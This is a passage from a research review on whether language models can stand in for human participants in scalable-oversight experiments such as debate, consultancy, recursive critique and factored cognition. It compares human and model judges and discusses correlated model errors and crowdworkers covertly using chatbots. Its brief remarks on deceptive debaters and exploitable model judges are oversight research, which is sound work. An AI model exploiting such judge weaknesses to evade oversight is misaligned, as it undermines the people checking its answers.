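In a crowdsourcing pipeline, online workers each do a short piece of a larger job. To edit an essay, for instance, some workers could mark the weak sentences, others rewrite them, and a third group choose the best rewrites. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt such pipelines with language models as the workers.

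The models could do some of the crowd workers' jobs, but their success depended on the skills a step required, the form in which the model received the work, and how well the person setting up the pipeline understood what models can do. People and models also responded differently to instructions, so if a step fails with a model, different wording might fix it. People who work through a web page also have safeguards that a plain prompt lacks, such as a form that rejects an empty answer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues thought that models needed safeguards too.

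Factored cognition experiments have the same problem. A model that did badly on Mosaic's trees might simply have misread one of the participants' norms. A model's success is also ambiguous, because the programmer may have spent days adapting the prompts to that model.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues suggested using such pipelines to compare people and models one step at a time, and then giving models only some of the steps. Comparing each step is more informative than a single score for the whole pipeline. A tree that mixes people and models would still have the weakness of Mosaic's oracles, since someone has to decide in advance which steps are safe to hand to models.

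### Human judges and long stories

The closest comparisons come from research on debate, most of which uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Many of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds, the same limit as in most Mosaic sessions, to choose between two answers. In one condition, the workers had only the story. In another, they also had short extracts that experienced writers had picked to support each answer. A third condition added the writers' arguments. Workers did best with the story and the extracts, and worst with the story alone. The arguments had no clear benefit.

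Ought had worried that short time limits made people rush, but in a pilot of this task, giving workers 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. Two minutes may still be too short for a story of that length.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), allowed up to five minutes per judgment and added counter-arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a larger group. When they had only a weak incentive to abstain, they chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments, 72.8 per cent with arguments, and 72.2 per cent with both arguments and counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant.

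In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with judges who could not read the story themselves. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers, and each could reveal up to 250 characters of it per turn. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong in half the cases, and judges were right 74 per cent of the time.

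The different results probably have much to do with what the judges could see. Judges in the earlier studies could search the story themselves, and those in the follow-up were right about three-quarters of the time even without arguments. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had only the debaters as a source. They were also more practised, since most participants belonged to a university debate team, and they could keep a debate going until they were satisfied. No study varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

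Michael and colleagues also replaced the debaters with GPT-4 while keeping human judges. Accuracy was then 78 per cent with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, so the advantage of debate disappeared. They thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that they might not have prompted it well enough. Someone who had tested only GPT-4 debaters would have concluded that debate was no better than listening to one unreliable expert.

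### People and models as judges of debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, for the debaters. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Both people and models judged the debates, which had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. A program marked which quotes came from the story. The main human test had 21 trained judges and 47 questions.

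| What the judge had | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A conversation with one consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

(The people who had no arguments answered a separate set of 24 questions. The human figure for the whole story comes from an earlier study.)

The model judge ranked the methods correctly. Both the model and people gained 28 percentage points from a debate compared with having no help, but people gained 18 points from a consultant and the model only six. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 22 points for the model and ten for people. With only model judges, the researchers would have overestimated that advantage by more than a factor of two.

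Another way to compare them is to ask how much of the disadvantage of not reading the story a debate makes up for:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with a debate}-\text{accuracy with no help}}{\text{accuracy with the story}-\text{accuracy with no help}}$$

This is about 62 per cent for the model. For people, it is 97 per cent if readers of the story score 89 per cent, or 70 per cent if they score 100. The model read the full story very well, so its lower score in debates was not due to generally weak reading. It seems to have been worse than people at deciding whom to believe.

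In one version of the debate, the judge could ask the debaters for clarification after each round. People were exactly as accurate with this option as without it, and in a larger test, model judges were less accurate with it. This bears on the harder half of claim (a), because a judge who asks questions is choosing what to look into without having read the text. Khan and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the consultancies where people chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending that answer. The debate result is only mild evidence against claim (a), since the debaters may already have been raising the most useful points.

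Human and model judges also made different mistakes. In a quarter of the debates that people misjudged, they had overlooked or misread something, and in 4 per cent they had clicked the wrong answer by mistake. Models favoured longer arguments, even poor ones, and sometimes accepted quotes that the program had not verified. Some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-4-Turbo could do so while remaining more than 98 per cent confident. Human judges of debates tended to be underconfident, so researchers could use their confidence to select more accurate verdicts. Keeping only the debates where a person was at least 75 per cent sure removed about a third of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 per cent.

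Models and people may also find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they convinced model judges. Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60, so by the paper's formula Claude 2.1 should win about 69 per cent of debates between them. With human judges, the two debaters produced very similar results. A developer who trained debaters to convince a model could therefore put a lot of effort into improvements that make no difference to people.

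The model judge did resemble the online workers in the first study by Parrish and colleagues in one respect, since both were more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. The arguments seem to help the side defending the wrong answer.

### Studies that use only models

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges to save money and time. They covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions per task, and made about five million model calls in total.

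Debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks where only the debaters could read the source text, it also beat letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, where judges and debaters had the same information but different abilities, debate did little or no better than the judge alone.

The second result matters for alignment because future systems may reason better than people, not just have read more. But we don't know whether it holds for human judges. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge models' training favoured answering questions directly, since developers test models that way and users mostly ask questions. If so, judging a debate would be unfamiliar to the models. People get more practice at judging arguments, for example in their families or on juries. However, many people could not follow a debate about a hard mathematical proof. Kenton and colleagues call for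 studies with human judges, who could do better or worse than the models.

Another problem with using a weaker model to represent a person is that the two can have about the same overall score but fail on different questions. A small model may know obscure facts and still make elementary mistakes in logic, so its weaknesses relative to a strong model may not resemble a person's.

Later work has moved further from questions about people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model judges supply the rewards for training stronger models. The paper notes that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. A test with model judges is the right test for developers who plan to use model judges in practice, but it gives only indirect evidence about plans that depend on people.

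### Reviewing answers, then reviewing the reviews

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewing a review is easier than reviewing the original answer. In their scheme, two people answer a question. A reviewer reads both answers, explains which parts are right and gives a new answer. At the next level, someone reads two such reviews along with the original answers, and so on.

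The participants were 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, who had up to 20 minutes per question at each level. Their accuracy rose steadily on two tests that went to the third level of review:

| Test | First answer | First review | Second review | Third review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |

More work alone would not have produced the same gains. A third review takes about as much work as seven first answers, and a majority vote among seven answers scored 57 per cent in English and 86 per cent in mathematics. However, each test had only 64 questions, so the last step in mathematics gained only about two questions.

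Models did not improve in the same way. On a range of other datasets, their reviews were mostly no more accurate than their first answers. When only one of the two answers was right, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, gave the right answer 42 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5 14B, a model from Alibaba, 56 per cent. When both were wrong, Gemma gave the right answer 14 per cent of the time and Qwen 1 per cent.

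Wen and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for people, but their scores allow an estimate. If two people's answers to a mathematics question were independent, exactly one would be right about 45 per cent of the time. If reviewers never spoiled two right answers or repaired two wrong ones, they would have had to choose correctly in about 86 per cent of these mixed cases to raise accuracy from 66 to 83 per cent. People were probably much better than the models at telling a good solution from a bad one, although the questions were different.

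A further experiment had people and models review the same model's answers, on the hardest mathematics questions and on an English test for language students. The first figure in each pair is for people, the second for the model:

| Test and model | Answering | Reviewing the model's answers | Reviewing its reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 44% / 46% | 53% / 48% | 56% / 51% |
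| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B | 44% / 63% | 69% / 62% | 70% / 64% |
| English, Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 52% | 59% / 62% | 67% / 65% |
| English, Qwen2.5 72B | 34% / 66% | 67% / 66% | 64% / 68% |

People did better than the models in six of the eight reviewing comparisons, even though they did worse at answering in all four cases. Each reviewing difference is small enough to be chance, because the human scores seem to rest on 64 judgments each. But people scored 19 to 31 points below the larger model in answering, and that gap practically vanished in reviewing. A model chosen to represent people because it answers questions about as well as they do could therefore differ considerably from them as a reviewer.

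These participants were not bounded in Ought's sense, because each level added context. A second reviewer, for example, saw the question, both answers and both reviews. The experiment shows that people can build on each other's work when they can read all of it, which is easier than working from one isolated piece.

### Many copies with the same mistakes

The model in the table above was reviewing its own answers, so whatever misled it the first time could mislead it again. A person reviewing the same answers would have different weaknesses. This difference matters for any tree that relies on ensembling, because combining answers corrects fewer errors when the same mistakes recur.

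Khan and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate the effect. Taking a majority of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on a debate raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19 per cent of the errors, so a single verdict must have been right about 79 per cent of the time. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

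$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If three votes are independent and each is correct with probability 0.79, the majority is correct with probability 0.89. The model's majority vote had an accuracy of only about 0.83, roughly what we would expect if the three votes were identical in six out of ten cases and independent in the rest. Using more than three votes did not improve accuracy further.

Combining up to six human judgments, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from differences between the debates the judges read, which Khan and colleagues could not separate from differences between the judges.

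Using several different models helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases where a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. Three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and at least 96 per cent repeated its wrong answer. The median of the three was wrong in at least 82 of the 84 cases. Some of the reference labels may themselves be wrong, which would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are. Even so, a vote among these models would have given almost no protection against the judging model's errors.

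A standard formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra judges. If the errors of any two of K judges have correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With ρ = 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.7. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that juries of models gain little when their errors are highly correlated, and recommends reporting the correlation along with the number of judges.

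People share mistakes too, as Ought's film-review judges did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people who supervise an AI system that they know is usually right, and finds that it is hard to help them in ways that improve their judgment. If every reviewer first sees the same confident answer from a model, their errors may also become correlated. The human advantage in ensembling therefore depends on people forming their views separately.

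### Cost, patience and a fresh start

Models are much cheaper and faster than people as participants. Khan and colleagues spent over 1,000 hours of human time on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each, and the main test alone took four weeks. Kenton and colleagues used models, so they could run millions of calls and vary the task, the judge and the rules of the debate.

Models also don't get bored, so they can avoid some of the careless mistakes that Khan and colleagues' judges made. Such mistakes make it harder to tell whether a task can be divided in principle. But models introduce other errors, which may be harder to recognise as noise because they recur reliably.

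The best argument for substitution may be that a model can answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Khan and colleagues could not give a person two questions about the same story, because the person would remember it from the first. Ought had similar trouble keeping participants from working on several parts of one tree. With a model, a researcher can test ten wordings of the same subquestion, each in a separate call, to study how wording affects the answer. But people and models respond differently to wording, so the results may not apply to people.

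Khan and colleagues sensibly used both models and people. They developed their debaters largely with model judges, which helped them decide what was worth testing with people. They then ran smaller human trials for five weeks before the main human test, so they didn't rely on models to estimate the human results.

How far a model can replace a person also depends on the task. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of the same debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and one version of Qwen agreed with them more closely than that. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people, which wouldn't matter much for choosing the better of two speeches. In Ought's film-review experiment, where a step passed if its score was above a threshold, replacing people with harsher judges could have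 changed many of the results.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also reports results for model judges that vary by dataset. It measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On PandaLM, the best model scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920. On Judge's Verdict, where people disagreed more among themselves, the best model scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. A model can match people easily when people's judgments are noisy, and such a match is little evidence that either is right.

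### Models that imitate participants

If ordinary models are poor substitutes for people, researchers might train or instruct a model to behave more like a person. *Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 154 published psychology experiments, covering 618 main effects and 138 interaction effects, and reported successful replications.

A main effect is a difference in average results when one condition changes. A simulation can get that difference right without matching how well people perform. Suppose people answer 60 per cent of questions correctly when they can read a page and 50 per cent when they can read a paragraph. A model that scores 95 and 90 per cent reproduces the direction of the effect. But a tree of workers who are right 90 per cent of the time behaves very differently from a tree of workers who are right half the time, so the simulation would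 provide almost no evidence about claim (a).

Centaur (Binz et al., 2025) is a language model trained on people's recorded choices in psychology experiments. Such a model could, in principle, predict how accurate people would be, not just which condition is harder. It should work best for short tasks that resemble its training data, such as choosing between two gambles. Splitting a hard question after reading 400 characters is unlike those tasks, and there is no large record of people doing it. To train a reliable imitation, researchers would first have to collect that record by running the human experiments that the model was supposed to replace.

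Critics of such models also object that a model can predict people's choices without reaching them the way people do. This objection matters more for factored cognition than for many other uses. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while a language model can copy hundreds from its context. An imitation that had learned people's typical choices but not their limits could look human on familiar tasks, yet handle a page of notes that would overwhelm a person given ten minutes to work.

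A less ambitious approach is to give the model a persona. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged debates about COVID-19 in the role of individual participants from a human study, using personas that included their age, education, politics and beliefs about the disease. This might reproduce the opinions a person brings to a debate, but it doesn't limit how much text the model can process or the knowledge it has from training.

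Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to judge debates, using 569 debates between people. It became a better judge when trained only on which answer was right, but a worse one when trained to reason like a person by imitating explanations that human judges had written. Human judges were more accurate than any of the models, so successful imitation should have improved its score. Presumably, the model picked up the judges' writing style but not their ability to judge.

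### Participants who use models themselves

New experiments with people would avoid these problems only if the participants did the work themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise text from language models, applied it to the workers' summaries, and concluded that models were already producing much of the text that people supposedly wrote on such platforms. Workers had a clear motive to use a model, since finishing sooner means earning more per hour.

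That was in 2023, and the temptation has surely grown as models have improved. Classifiers can be wrong about individual texts, and a worker who rewords a model's answer is harder to catch. Summaries are also easier to delegate than some other work. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, workers had 90 seconds and only had to choose between two answers, so they would have had little time to consult a chatbot. In a factored cognition experiment, the job most at risk is writing subquestions, because any chatbot can supply such short texts. Claim (a) also depends most on people doing this job.

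A modest amount of cheating could greatly distort the results. Suppose people handle 70 per cent of pieces correctly and a model 95 per cent, and participants secretly pass 40 per cent of the pieces to the model. The measured accuracy per piece is then

$$0.6\times 0.70+0.4\times 0.95=0.80$$

If a tree needs ten correct pieces in a row and errors are independent, the chance of success would rise from about 3 per cent to 11 per cent, so researchers would credit people with nearly four times their real success rate. The context limit would fail too, because a chatbot might identify a published story from 400 characters and supply its ending.

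Not every recent human study has this weakness. Michael and colleagues' participants were university employees, and many of their sessions took place at set times. Wen and colleagues' annotators worked scheduled hours and answered only 34 per cent of the harder English questions correctly. The larger Qwen model got 66 per cent, so most of the annotators were probably not asking a model for the answers.

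Supervised sessions and unpublished texts would remove much of the remaining doubt. They would cost more than an online platform, but not necessarily a prohibitive amount. Ought's participants worked 150 hours a week in October 2019, about as much as four full-time employees, and a researcher could supervise four people in a room without phones. After a few days, though, they would remember each other's branches, so a study that needs isolated workers would have to bring in many more people for a few hours each.
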